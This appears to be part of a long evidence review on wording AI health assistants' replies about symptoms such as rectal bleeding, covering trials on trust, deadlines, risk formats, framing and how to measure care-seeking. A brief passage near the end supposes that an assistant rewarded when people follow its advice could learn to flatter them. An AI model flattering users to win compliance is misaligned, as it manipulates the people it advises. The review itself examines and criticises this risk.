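People believe advice more easily when it matches what they expected. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 US adults conversations between a fictional patient and an adviser. They told participants the adviser was a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. In one conversation, the patient had chest discomfort. Half of the participants read the expected advice, which was to get emergency care immediately. The others read that a heart attack was unlikely and that the patient should treat acid reflux.

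Participants rated whether the patient should follow the advice on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 4 (definitely yes). These are the gaps between the average ratings:

| Comparison | Gap |
| --- | --- |
| Human nurse over ChatGPT, all advice | 0.14 |
| Human nurse over AI nurse, all advice | 0.16 |
| Expected over unexpected advice about cholesterol | 0.16 |
| Expected over unexpected advice about chest discomfort | 0.41 |

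People trusted the human nurse a little more than the AI, but for chest discomfort, whether the advice matched their expectations mattered more than who gave it. The researchers excluded anyone who couldn't correctly say who had given the advice, which should, if anything, have exaggerated the effect of the source. Calling the AI a nurse made no clear difference to how credible people found its advice.

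People found it harder to accept advice that a patient with chest discomfort could stay at home than advice that the patient should go to hospital. The German diarist with a sore throat reacted the opposite way and thought Ada's advice to go to the emergency room was exaggerated. Both reactions fit the idea that people judge advice against their own first guess. If so, a plain warning about bowel cancer will convince people who already suspected something serious more easily than people who were sure they had piles. The second group needs a reason to reconsider, such as that three weeks is too long to leave bleeding unexplained.

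An assistant's recommendation can change which diagnosis people choose. In November 2026, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues reported an online experiment in *What's the Difference?* in which 81 people each judged eight descriptions of symptoms. For each one, they chose one of three diagnoses, heard a recorded recommendation that supposedly came from an AI, and chose again. They changed their choice 45.7% of the time when the recommendation contradicted it and 1.2% of the time when the recommendation agreed with it.

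The contrast is partly to be expected, because people rarely have a reason to change an answer that someone has just confirmed. The more useful finding is that nearly half of the contradictions changed people's answers, even though the recordings were scripted and the researchers hadn't checked whether any diagnosis was correct. Agreement also raised people's confidence by about one point on a seven-point scale. An assistant that begins by agreeing with someone who writes "it's probably just piles" could therefore make them more certain of an untested guess.

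Half of the recommendations came in a warm, humanlike voice with breaths and hesitations, and the other half in a flat, mechanical one. The voice made no detectable difference to people's choices, confidence or speed. The estimate for choices was too imprecise to rule out a large effect, though the one for confidence was much more precise. The words were identical in both voices, so the experiment didn't test the effect of wording. It also measured which diagnosis people chose, not whether they would see a doctor.

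### Imagined symptoms

Almost none of the people in these experiments were worried about their own health. Bean and colleagues paid people £2.25 to play a patient, and note that the role-play left out the urgency and stress of real symptoms. Kopka and colleagues' participants read about other people's symptoms, spent about four minutes on the task and earned an extra €0.06 for a correct final answer. Landrum and colleagues asked participants whether a fictional patient should take the advice, and caution that people's judgements may change when they are frightened or in pain themselves.

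These studies can't test the main disagreement between the three views because their participants aren't afraid. Someone playing a patient with rectal bleeding has no reason to dread a colonoscopy or to close the chat at the word "cancer". They can also choose "see a doctor" without having to go. The experiments therefore probably overstate how willing people are to seek care.

Kopka and colleagues' interviewees responded to too much information by choosing to see a doctor, while the research on information avoidance links feeling overwhelmed with staying away. The setting may explain the difference, because saying "I'd see a doctor" is an easy way to finish an interview task, while closing the chat is easier for a frightened person at home.

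Imagining symptoms could also affect how well people describe them. Participants have to pick out the important facts from a page that includes irrelevant details, while real patients know what worries them and can check whether the pain has moved. But real patients may be embarrassed, or may leave out the detail that scares them most. We don't know which effect is larger, so the losses Bean and colleagues found could overstate or understate the losses among real users.

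Sayres and colleagues came closer to real use, because their participants asked about their own rashes, headaches and abdominal pain. But they told participants not to act on the answers, and measured satisfaction rather than care. Such gaps are common. Wang, RW and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, reviewed 286 studies available by July 2025 and found only seven that documented people using chatbots outside a researcher's instructions. Ten covered symptom assessment or managing one's own care, and the evidence on whether people would follow a chatbot's advice or seek care came mostly from what they said they intended to do. (One of the few studies to ask people weeks later what they had done after getting AI advice comes up in the next section.)

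## Which wordings and next steps lead more people to seek help?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, randomly assigned 2,302 UK adults to 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

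For the conversations about problems, the researchers also tested every combination of three variations in GPT-4o's instructions. They gave it either a basic safety prompt or a fuller one based on psychological therapies, asked it for either general or actionable advice, and either included or withheld the person's demographic details and questionnaire answers. Only including the personal details reliably raised the share of people who followed the advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%. The interval for that gain runs from almost nothing to 8 percentage points.

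This result is only weak evidence against giving a next step with every warning, because asking for actionable advice hardly changed the conversations. Luettgau and colleagues measured how many actionable suggestions GPT-4o made relative to the length of each conversation. Discussing a problem instead of a hobby raised this measure by 0.52, while asking for actionable advice raised it by 0.02. Almost everyone who discussed a problem was already getting suggestions, so the trial compared plenty of next steps with very slightly more. People can also more easily claim to have followed vague advice than specific advice. After one walk, someone could say they had followed advice to "look after your health", but not advice to book a blood test.

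The benefit of personal details even fits one version of the next-step view, since a model that has been told someone works nights can suggest a step they can manage.

The 75.6% figure is a poor guide to how many people would ring a GP about bleeding, because the participants were not recruited as patients and much of the advice was probably easier to follow than "take a stool sample". People who discussed health reported following the advice 73% of the time, but for problems rated very severe the figure was 62%. All these figures are self-reported. The 16-point gap is between advice about problems and advice about hobbies, so it doesn't measure the effect of wording.

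### Plans and deadlines

Stronger evidence on next steps comes from research on if–then plans, which psychologists call implementation intentions. Someone who intends to ring the GP turns that goal into a plan by deciding, "If I've finished breakfast tomorrow, then I'll ring the surgery." According to *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions*, such plans are thought to work in two ways. The situation in the "if" part comes to mind more easily, so the person notices when it arrives, and a strong mental link between that situation and the planned action makes acting more automatic.

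The most cited meta-analysis of planning covers 94 studies with more than 8,000 people and found an average effect of d = 0.65 on reaching goals of all kinds. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites work by Presseau and colleagues in which planning had effects of 0.19 to 0.77 on self-reported health behaviour, but only 0.14 to 0.37 on behaviour measured objectively. If 50 in 100 people would have acted without a plan, an effect of 0.65 would raise that to about 76, while effects of 0.14 to 0.37 would raise it to between 56 and 66. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026), a newer meta-analysis of 42 studies, also found a fairly modest effect (0.31).

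The evidence is mixed on whether making a plan leads more people to complete cancer screening. *Interventions for cancer screening among Chinese Americans* cites a study in which 92% of people who had formed a plan completed their screening, compared with 69% of those who hadn't. But in the largest trial, which used the same kind of stool test that the 56-year-old needs, a planning tool did not increase screening.

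In *Behavioural interventions to increase uptake of FIT colorectal screening in Scotland (TEMPO)*, Robb, Young and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 40,000 people aged 50 and over, who were due a routine screening kit by post, to receive different mailings. Some got a letter with a bold sentence asking them to return the kit within one, two or four weeks, "or as soon as possible". Some got a sheet that asked them to draw lines matching reasons for not doing the test with tips for dealing with them. For example, they could match "If I keep putting off using the FIT" with leaving the kit by the toilet as a reminder. Others got both, and a control group got the standard letter. Laboratory records showed who returned a usable test within three months.

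| Sent with the kit | Returned a usable test |
| --- | --- |
| Standard letter | 66.0% |
| Letter with a two-week deadline | 68.0% |
| Standard letter and planning sheet | 63.2% |

The two-week deadline had the best result of the eight combinations, and the planning sheet on its own had the worst. Among people without a deadline, the sheet lowered the share who returned the test by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 4.7). It made no difference among people with a deadline. Perhaps the sheet's list of reasons for not doing the test gave some people reasons they hadn't thought of. If so, an assistant should ask what might stop the person rather than suggest possible obstacles.

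The deadline's gain of 2.0 points is less certain (0.2 to 3.9), and Robb and colleagues found little evidence of a lasting increase across all three deadlines without the sheet. They have stronger evidence that deadlines got tests back sooner and reduced the number of reminder letters. Acting sooner would also be worthwhile for someone with three weeks of bleeding. If the 2-point gain is real, Robb and colleagues estimate that the deadline sentence would bring in 39,000 more people and prevent 23 deaths from bowel cancer in each two-year round of screening, at almost no cost.

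The contrast with earlier planning studies may depend on who writes the plan. *Increasing uptake of FIT colorectal screening*, the protocol for the same trial, notes that ready-made plans had had limited success in bowel screening, while plans people wrote themselves seemed to raise uptake. The trial asked people to draw lines between printed statements so that the plan would feel like their own, but this evidently wasn't enough. An assistant can ask, "When could you ring them?" and let the person answer. None of these trials tested that with an AI, and the people in the Scottish trial had no symptoms and already had the kit at home.

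### Answering people's reasons for not going

A plan doesn't help someone who has decided not to seek help. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested whether an app could change such people's minds. Users of Koko, a peer-support app for stressful situations, were randomly assigned to one of two versions when they joined. Software and human moderators then identified 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, most often suicidal thoughts or self-injury. All of them saw a list of crisis services.

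In one version, a scripted bot also asked people how likely they were to use the services. About one in five said "very likely". The rest saw five common worries and could tap one to read a few sentences about it. For example, people who tapped the worry that a call would bring the police read that emergency services are sent out in fewer than 1% of cases.

The app later asked everyone whether they had used any of the services, and 41.3% replied, typically about 11 hours after seeing the list. Of those who replied, 48.9% of the group that got the questions and answers said they had used a service, compared with 39.8% of the control group. Counting everyone who didn't reply as not having used one lowers the figures to 20.5% and 16.1%, a smaller but still statistically significant difference.

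The people who replied may differ from those who didn't. Morris also co-founded Koko. It is unclear which part of the intervention worked. Only one group was asked how likely they were to seek help, and that question alone may have prompted some people to seek it. Viewing more of the answers, or any particular one, was not linked with using a service.

Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) ran a similar trial in the Netherlands, reported in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*. The 1,222 participants had taken a self-test on a helpline's website, had severe suicidal thoughts and were unlikely to contact the helpline. Participants in both groups first chose their main reason for not contacting it. Half then got a message about that reason, with quotes from counsellors and someone who had sought help, and half got general advice.

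Of the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those who got the tailored message clicked the link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who got general advice, a difference that chance could easily explain. The tailored message did make people say they were more likely to contact the helpline later, by about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale, so a trial that measured only intentions would have looked successful. Because the helpline is anonymous, nobody knows whether they did contact it later.

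The Dutch result makes it more plausible that Koko's question contributed to the effect, but the trials measured different outcomes. One measured whether people used any crisis service within hours, and the other whether they immediately clicked one link. Both tested fixed text. An assistant could reply to the person's own words, which might work better or might feel like being argued with.

The most common reason for not seeking help in the Dutch trial was "I don't think that my problems are serious enough", which is much like the reasons people give for ignoring a lump or bleeding. Jaroszewski and colleagues had deliberately left out a similar reason because their software couldn't determine whether a user was wrong to think they were safe. The assistant can respond to this reason when someone has rectal bleeding, because the advice to see a GP after three weeks applies however serious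 the bleeding feels.

### Numbers or words

Words such as "rare" and "common" lead people to think a risk is much bigger than it is. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten trials in which people read about a medicine's side effects. The words came from a European Commission scheme in which "common" means between 1 and 10 people in 100, and "rare" means between 1 and 10 in 10,000. People who read "common" estimated the risk about 35 percentage points higher than people who got the number, and those who read "rare" about 10 points higher. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 33 studies, found that people's average estimate ranged from 7% to 21% for "rare" and from 34% to 71% for "common".

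Under the Commission's scheme, a 2 in 100 chance of bowel cancer counts as "common", but if an assistant used that word, many readers would think their chance of cancer was at least one in three. "Uncommon" officially means a risk lower than 2 in 100, but readers would probably still overestimate their risk if the assistant used it.

Numbers help, but they don't solve the problem completely. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 people taking statins, who estimated the chance of a "rare" side effect at 18.0% when they read the word and 2.1% when they read the number. In Büchter and colleagues' trials, at most half of the people who had just read a number repeated it correctly. Still, people's estimates were more accurate with numbers than with words, and they preferred numbers.

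If vague words make people overestimate the risk, "this can be a sign of cancer" might send more people to the GP than "2 in 100" does. None of these trials can confirm this, because researchers asked participants about taking a medicine, mostly an imaginary one. Supporters of plain warnings who argue from honesty would have to reject the vague wording even if it led more people to seek help, because it would work by leaving them with a false belief.

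The way a risk is expressed in numbers also affects how large it seems. Pighin (2023) reports that people judge a risk of "1 in 200" to be greater than "5 in 1,000", though the two are equal, and are more willing to act on it in imaginary scenarios. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, surveyed 5,520 people in the UK and found that a risk of dying seemed higher when given as a number of people out of 10,000 than as a percentage. They recommend using mainly percentages and adding the other format for balance, but note that most of the effects were small.

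*Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids, advises saying who the number is about and over what time. By that standard, "Of every 100 people who see a GP about bleeding, about 2 get a diagnosis of bowel cancer within a year" is better than "Your chance of cancer is 2%", which leaves out both. Readers can also see from the longer wording that the figure comes from people who had gone to a doctor, so it may be too high for someone who hasn't.

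In their review *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) judged the evidence on how probability formats affect perceptions far stronger than the evidence on how they affect behaviour or even intentions. Four studies in *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Laboratory Test Results* asked whether people would contact their doctor about a test result. In two, the format made no difference. In the other two, people with nearly normal results were more likely to want to contact the doctor after seeing plain numbers than after seeing the result on a line. Fewer still wanted to when the line marked where a result becomes harmful, so that mark may be useful where the aim is to reduce needless visits.

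### Explaining a test result

Natural frequencies are counts of people followed through each step, such as having a disease and then testing positive. They help most when someone has to combine several probabilities. Suppose the 56-year-old's stool test comes back high. Using the Scottish results from Digby and colleagues, an assistant could tell them that:

- about 17 in 1,000 people with bowel symptoms have cancer
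- 86% of people with cancer get a high result
- 22% of people without cancer get one too

To work out their own chance of cancer, they would have to calculate

(0.017 × 0.86) ÷ (0.017 × 0.86 + 0.983 × 0.22) ≈ 6%

Many people would see the 86% and assume they have cancer. With natural frequencies, the assistant would say: "Of 1,000 people who take the test, about 230 get a high result. About 14 of those 230 have cancer." The chance of cancer after a high result is therefore about 6%.

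*Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which 24% of people solved such problems with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. Even with natural frequencies, about three quarters of people still got the answer wrong, so an assistant should give the answer as well as the counts. This result has no bearing on whether someone goes for the test.

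### Gains, losses and other untested choices

A message can describe the gain from acting ("Bowel cancer is easier to treat if found early") or the loss from waiting ("The longer you leave it, the harder it may be to treat"). Freeman and colleagues call the effect of such framing on how people see risks one of the most robust findings in psychology, but say its size has to be measured in each situation. Ancker and colleagues also found that framing changes perceptions and feelings. Neither finding shows which version gets more people with symptoms to a doctor.

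Describing what people gain by getting tested may be safer for those who are frightened, because describing what they could lose otherwise could confirm their doubts about treatment. Someone who is sure they have piles may need to hear about the losses. These are guesses, and an assistant that doesn't know whether the person is frightened or sure it's piles is probably better off describing the gains, which also gives the reader a reason to think the test is useful.

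There is even less evidence on how many causes to mention. Kopka and colleagues' interviewees were confused by long lists, and Bagarić found that people read about more severe problems when those came first, but neither study compared replies that gave one cause with replies that gave six. Naming only cancer or only piles would mislead. A reasonable compromise is to name two or three causes and give a number for how likely the dangerous one is.

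There are also no trials of how to state uncertainty in a reply about symptoms. If an assistant admits that it can't tell what is wrong, or that its figure comes from people who differ from the user, the user might trust it more or might take the admission as permission to wait. A sensible precaution is to give the uncertainty as the reason for the next step, as in "I can't tell the cause from here, which is why you need the test."

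Advice on when to return is standard in medicine, and the guidance on low stool-test results depends on it. This advice matters because people who have had a normal result may wait longer to seek help for a later symptom, as Macleod and colleagues reported. The closest evidence on wording comes from the Scottish deadline, which suggests that giving a date works at least a little better than saying "soon". No one has shown that this is true for people deciding whether a symptom has gone on too long.

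### AI messages about bowel screening

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) tested AI-written messages about bowel cancer screening in their trial *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*. They analysed results for 915 US adults aged 45 to 75 who had never had bowel screening. Participants read a short story, a patient leaflet by experts or a single message from GPT-4.1, or they chatted with GPT-4.1 in the style of a counsellor who helps people find their own reasons to change. GPT-4.1 tailored both the single message and the chat to details such as the person's age and gender.

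People rated how strongly they intended to have a stool test within a year, from 0 to 100, before and after the intervention. The average started at 32. Compared with the story, the leaflet raised intentions by 7.5 points, the single AI message by 12.9 and the chatbot by 13.8. For colonoscopy, the AI messages raised intentions more than the story did, but not more than the leaflet. Perhaps it is easier to persuade people to have the less unpleasant test.

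The chat took about three minutes longer than the single message and had no detectable benefit, although the trial couldn't rule out a small one. Coding of the conversations showed that the chatbot spent most of its turns giving information and discussing concrete details, and seldom helped people make a plan, which may explain the result. It's unclear whether a chatbot that asked "When will you ring?" would do better.

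The AI messages were about 5 or 6 points better than the leaflet, but they were tailored, easier to read and warmer, so the trial doesn't show which of these differences helped. The result is consistent with the personalisation finding from Luettgau and colleagues but doesn't prove it. Nobody checked whether anyone had a test. The Dutch helpline's message raised intentions but not clicks, so a 13-point gain in intention may lead to a much smaller gain in completed tests, or none.

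### The reply, one sentence at a time

The table shows a rewritten reply to the 56-year-old. "Borrowed" means the evidence comes from leaflets, letters, scripted apps or other settings without a conversational AI.

| Sentence | Reason for it | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "You need a stool test, because three weeks of bleeding at 56 should have an explanation." | Action first, fitted to the person | Personalising: tested with AI. Order: borrowed, with mixed results |
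| "I can't tell the cause from here, but the test will help your GP find out." | Ties uncertainty to the action | Untested |
| "Often it is piles or a small tear, and sometimes inflammatory bowel disease." | A few causes, likeliest first | Untested, apart from indirect evidence on order |
| "Of every 100 people who see a GP about bleeding, about 2 get a diagnosis of bowel cancer within a year and 98 don't." | A number, who it describes and both sides of it | Borrowed, for beliefs only |
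| "That's worth checking, because bowel cancer is much easier to treat if it's found early." | Explains why a small risk matters, and names the gain | Borrowed. Gain against loss is untested for symptoms |
| "Ring your GP surgery when it next opens, say you're 56 and have had blood in your stool for three weeks, and ask for a FIT." | A time, an action and the words to use | Borrowed. Asking for actionable advice made no clear difference with AI |
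| "Is there anything that might stop you ringing?" | Finds the person's own obstacle | Borrowed, from two trials that disagree |
| "If the result is low but the bleeding carries on, go back." | Guards against false reassurance | Untested |
| "Call 111 if your stools turn black or dark red, and go to A&E if the bleeding won't stop." | Signs that change the advice | Untested |

The 2 in 100 figure comes from Herbert and colleagues' study of UK patients. Once the person has a kit, the assistant can add, "Try to send it back by Friday week." The evidence for this wording is stronger than for most entries in the table, because the Scottish trial measured what people did.

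Nobody has tested the reply as a whole, and the effects of its sentences can't simply be added up. Some sentences may weaken the effect of others, since each one makes the reply longer. A shorter version should keep the test, the figure, the point about early treatment, the phone call and the last line. The question about obstacles could wait until the person replies.

The gains are likely to be small. If the personalised version raised the share of people who ring the GP by 4 percentage points, as personal details did for GPT-4o's advice in general, the share in the earlier example of 1,000 people would rise from 70% to 74%, and the number who get a test would rise from 313 to 331.

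### An emergency and a very anxious user

Suppose the same person writes back that the bleeding is now heavy and hasn't stopped. Most of the table should go:

"Go to A&E now. Bleeding that won't stop needs treatment tonight, whatever is causing it. Is there someone who can take you? If you can't get there safely, call 999."

The odds of cancer don't affect this decision. The reply still includes a reason, because many people who don't follow urgent advice don't believe it, and a question about transport, which the assistant can help with straight away. A long list of worries would waste time. None of the trials tested wording for a physical emergency, and the crisis services in the Koko trial are only a distant comparison, so this version is based mostly on judgement.

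Now suppose the bleeding is light, but the person writes that they have been searching the web for three nights and are certain they are dying. They already have the threat in mind, and need the odds and the way out:

"Most people with bleeding don't have cancer. Of every 100 who see a GP about it, about 98 aren't diagnosed with bowel cancer in the next year. You still need a test, and you take the sample yourself. If it were cancer, finding it early would give you the best chance of successful treatment. When could you ring the surgery tomorrow? You don't need to search any more until then. Go to A&E if the bleeding won't stop, and call 111 if your stools turn black or dark red."

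The facts are the same as before. If the person asks again an hour later whether it could be cancer, reassuring them again could encourage more checking, as Pan's conversations suggest. The assistant would do better to refer back to the phone call and ask if anything has changed. The reply should be different for an equally anxious person with a harmless twinge that doctors have already checked. It should not suggest a test or new signs to watch for.

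These versions assume that the assistant can recognise anxiety from a message. It will sometimes be wrong, so both versions still include the test and the signs that mean someone needs urgent help.

### Is this manipulation?

All of this means choosing words for their effect on what people do. Someone could fairly object that the 56-year-old asked for information, but the assistant tried to persuade them to take a stool test.

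Part of the reply to this is that the assistant has to choose what to put first and how to word it, and 2%, "2 in 100" and "1 in 50" all feel different. Freeman and colleagues place health messages on a scale from purely informing to purely persuading, and say that choosing context for a number without persuading is hard, "if not impossible". Every wording has some influence, but that doesn't make every wording acceptable.

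A better test is whether the wording works by giving the person a true belief or an easier way to act, and whether the assistant could explain its choice without spoiling the effect. "I suggested ringing when they open because people tend to put it off" passes, but "I wrote 1 in 50 because it sounds scarier than 2 in 100" fails. An invented deadline also fails, although the Scottish deadline passes because it only asks people to reply by a date "or as soon as possible". The sentence about the police in the Koko trial corrected a mistaken fear, so it left people better able to decide for themselves.

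Robb and colleagues did not tell people they were in a trial. They argued that the different letters didn't limit anyone's freedom to make an informed choice, since everyone also got the standard leaflet about screening. That defence is reasonable for one sentence in a letter, but weaker for an assistant that knows someone's fears and can adjust every reply to them. The same personalisation seems to make advice more effective.

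The risk grows if a company trains an assistant to get as many people as possible to follow its advice. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to report following advice after conversations in which GPT-4o flattered them or sought their approval. These are only correlations, but an assistant rewarded when people follow its advice could learn to flatter them. People also followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, so an assistant that misjudged the urgency would do more harm if it were persuasive.

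For these reasons, the assistant should aim for appropriate care and let the user say no. If the 56-year-old reads the odds and decides not to have the test, the assistant can check that they understand the benefit of finding cancer early and ask what put them off. It should then tell them which changes would make waiting dangerous, and leave the decision to them.

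## Measuring what people do after the conversation

Suppose researchers recruit people who have had rectal bleeding for three weeks, then show half of them the cancer-first reply and the other half the test-first reply. They could then read the conversations, or ask people how helpful the reply was or whether they plan to ring their GP. These methods are easy, but they wouldn't show which reply led more people to get tested.

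People mostly decide whether to seek help after the conversation, so a transcript usually shows only the advice they were given. *PatientAgentBench* (July 2026), a benchmark for health assistants, grades triage advice against a rubric. A reply fails if it recommends self-care for symptoms that need emergency attention, and is adequate if it recommends an appropriate level of care. This is a sensible check on accuracy, but the cancer-first and test-first replies both recommend a GP and a stool test, so they could easily get the same grade even if one of them led twice as many people to see a doctor. Conversation length is no better a guide to whether people seek help. In the largest study by Sayres and colleagues, people averaged 4.5 turns with the assistant that asked questions and 3.7 with the ordinary one. They may have been more engaged, or may just have needed longer to get an answer.

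People can rate a symptom checker highly and still not follow its advice. In the American survey of Isabel users, *Patient Perspectives on the Usefulness of an Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Symptom Checker*, 90% of respondents said the symptom checker had given them useful information, but only about half of those advised to go to an emergency department went. Someone may even rate a reply highly because it gave them a reason to stay at home.

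### How often intentions lead to action

Stated intentions are closer to what researchers want to know. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change*, describe three meta-analyses of experiments that strengthened people's intentions and then recorded what they did. The largest is *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), by Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran. The other two are by Rhodes and Dickau, on physical activity, and by McDermott and colleagues, on physical activity and healthy eating.

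| Meta-analysis | Experiments | Effect on intention (d) | Effect on behaviour (d) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Webb and Sheeran | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Rhodes and Dickau | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| McDermott and colleagues | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

Behaviour changed between a third and two thirds as much as intentions did. With the conversion used for fear appeals, an effect of 0.66 would raise the number of people who intend to act from 50 in 100 to about 77, and an effect of 0.36 would raise the number who act from 50 to about 66. The true gap may be a little smaller, because the reviews included only experiments that clearly changed intentions, and some of those will have overestimated the change by chance.

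Researchers who measure only intentions can also miss a message that works. Webb and Sheeran found 15 more experiments that barely changed intentions (0.07) but had a small effect on behaviour (0.20).

*The Intention–Behavior Gap*, by the same two psychologists (Sheeran and Webb, 2016), attributes most of the gap to people who intend to act but don't, rather than to people who act without intending to. *Beyond the cross‐section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which 46% of people who intended to exercise didn't. In the earlier example of 1,000 people with rectal bleeding, 30% of those who intended to contact their GP didn't. If that figure were 46%, the number who got a test would drop from 313 to about 241. The gap is probably smaller for a single phone call, though, because exercise takes repeated effort.

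Poor questions account for part of the gap between intention and behaviour. Jekauc and colleagues recommend that the question about intention and the record of behaviour match in target, action, context and time. If the record shows whether someone phoned their surgery on Tuesday, a matching question on Monday would be "Do you intend to ring your GP surgery tomorrow about the bleeding?" rather than "Would you see a doctor?"

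People also forget to act on their intentions. Sheeran and Webb describe an experiment in which 8% of young, healthy participants forgot what they had intended to do after a delay of five seconds, and 24% forgot when they were distracted. They also report that people who worried about an upcoming psychotherapy appointment were more likely to miss it, even when they strongly intended to go. If an assistant's warning about cancer had the same effect, it could strengthen people's intention to see a doctor while making them less likely to go.

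Intentions also predict health behaviour less well among people in more deprived circumstances, according to Conner and Norman. A reply that persuades people equally in rich and poor areas could therefore still widen the gap in who gets care.

Some researchers defend measuring intentions. Critics of a study of climate messages by Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues said that such studies must measure behaviour. In *Reply to Dablander et al* (2025), Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues agree that behaviour matters but say it isn't the only valid goal. For messages about symptoms, measuring intentions could help narrow twenty wordings down to three before an expensive trial. At least one of the three should be calm, in case the frightening wordings do well only on intentions.

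### What to count

A trial of framing needs outcomes that distinguish appropriate care from more care. The table gives six, with the time limits only as examples.

| Outcome | What to record | Example with rectal bleeding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appropriate care | Whether the person got the level of care that doctors judge right, in time | Contacts a GP within a week and returns the stool test within a month |
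| Time to care | Days from the conversation to the first contact with the right service | Rings the surgery after three days |
| Missed emergency | Someone who needed urgent care and didn't get it in time | Stays at home after the bleeding becomes heavy |
| Needless visit | A visit to a more urgent service than the case needed | Goes to A&E with light bleeding |
| Distress | Scores on a standard anxiety questionnaire, soon after the conversation and weeks later | Still can't sleep after a low test result |
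| Continued avoidance | Someone who still has the problem and is avoiding care or the subject | Is still bleeding after a month and has stopped looking |

Doctors should judge a visit by what the person could have known before leaving home. A stool test that comes back low isn't needless, because nobody could have known the result without it.

Measures of time to care have to include people who never seek it. Suppose a frightening reply sends half its readers to the GP the next day and deters the rest from going at all. The average wait among those who went would be one day, which would make the reply look very effective.

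Researchers also need to know whether the advice was right. Winn and colleagues and Miller and colleagues found that symptom checker users more often moved to less urgent plans than to more urgent ones. *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* criticizes both studies for not showing whether the advice was accurate or safe. Some of the users who moved to less urgent plans may have cancelled a visit they needed.

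### What surveys, records, doctors and logs miss

No single method can measure all six outcomes.

| Method | Good for | Misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow-up survey | Reasons, distress and care that no record covers | People who don't reply, and things they misremember or would rather not admit |
| Linked health records | Visits, tests and admissions, even for people who ignore surveys | Care outside the linked services, and why someone stayed at home |
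| Review by doctors | Whether the care was appropriate | Symptoms the person never mentioned |
| App logs | What people typed and whether they asked again | Everything after they close the app |

Even very large sets of conversation logs can omit whether people sought care afterwards. *Engagement With the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Coronavirus Self-Checker* analysed more than 16 million completed conversations with the US public health agency's symptom checker. From these, the researchers could say only that, if all users had followed the advice, 69.3% might not have sought medical care.

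Even behaviour inside an app can be ambiguous. Accorsi and colleagues found that users of the Brazilian app spent about 9.5 seconds on each screen and took this as a sign of an efficient interface, but some users may have been tapping through without reading. The researchers also couldn't track people who left before finishing a single set of questions, so anyone who closed the app at that stage because a question frightened them would be missing from the data.

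Health records don't show why someone has no recorded visit. The person may have got better, paid for a private appointment or been too scared to go. Researchers can link records for everyone and then phone a random sample of the people with no recorded visit.

At least one recent study, by Cotte and colleagues, looked at both what patients intended to do after using an AI symptom assessment and what care they then got. Cheng (2026), who summarises the study in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, reports that the assessment reduced uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of care.

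Even with good records, a comparison can be unfair. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) compared users and non-users of Ash, an AI for mental health, among people with chronic conditions. On average, active users reported that their mental health had led them to skip or delay 1.11 kinds of care for those conditions, compared with 1.55 for non-users. Ash may have helped them, but people who keep using an app may also be more likely to keep up with their prescriptions. Randomly assigning who gets the app is the best way to rule this out.

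### Judging safety in a Swiss emergency centre

*A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center* (Meer, Rahm and colleagues, 2024) shows how doctors can judge the safety of self-triage. At a hospital in Baden, Switzerland, 2,543 adults entered their symptoms into a symptom checker on a tablet between November 2019 and May 2020. Staff then treated them as usual. Neither the patients nor the reviewing doctors saw the checker's advice about urgency.

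One doctor from a first panel read each patient's symptom report and set a range of acceptable urgency. The symptom checker's advice fell below that range for 210 patients (8.3%). Two more doctors then reviewed these cases, and both judged the advice not urgent enough in 50 of them (2.0%). A panel of five doctors read the hospital's discharge reports for those 50 and rated how likely the advice would have been to put the patient's life or health at risk.

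The researchers called an error potentially hazardous if all five doctors thought such a risk likely or rather likely. No case met that standard. Four met a looser standard, added after the original plan, that required only a majority of the doctors to agree. With 2,543 patients, these results are compatible with true rates of up to about 0.12% (1 in 850) under the first standard and 0.36% under the second. Both are below the 1% limit the researchers had set in advance.

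Several rounds of review make sense because doctors disagree about urgency. In 80 cases, panel members accidentally assessed the same patient twice and reached different recommendations. But the process could only remove errors from the list, not add any. If the first doctor wrongly accepted the advice, nobody else looked at the case.

The symptom checker was also cautious. It recommended emergency or immediate treatment for 68% of patients and self-care for only 3%, so it rarely gave advice that could have kept a seriously ill person at home. The first panel judged its advice too urgent for 17.7% of patients.

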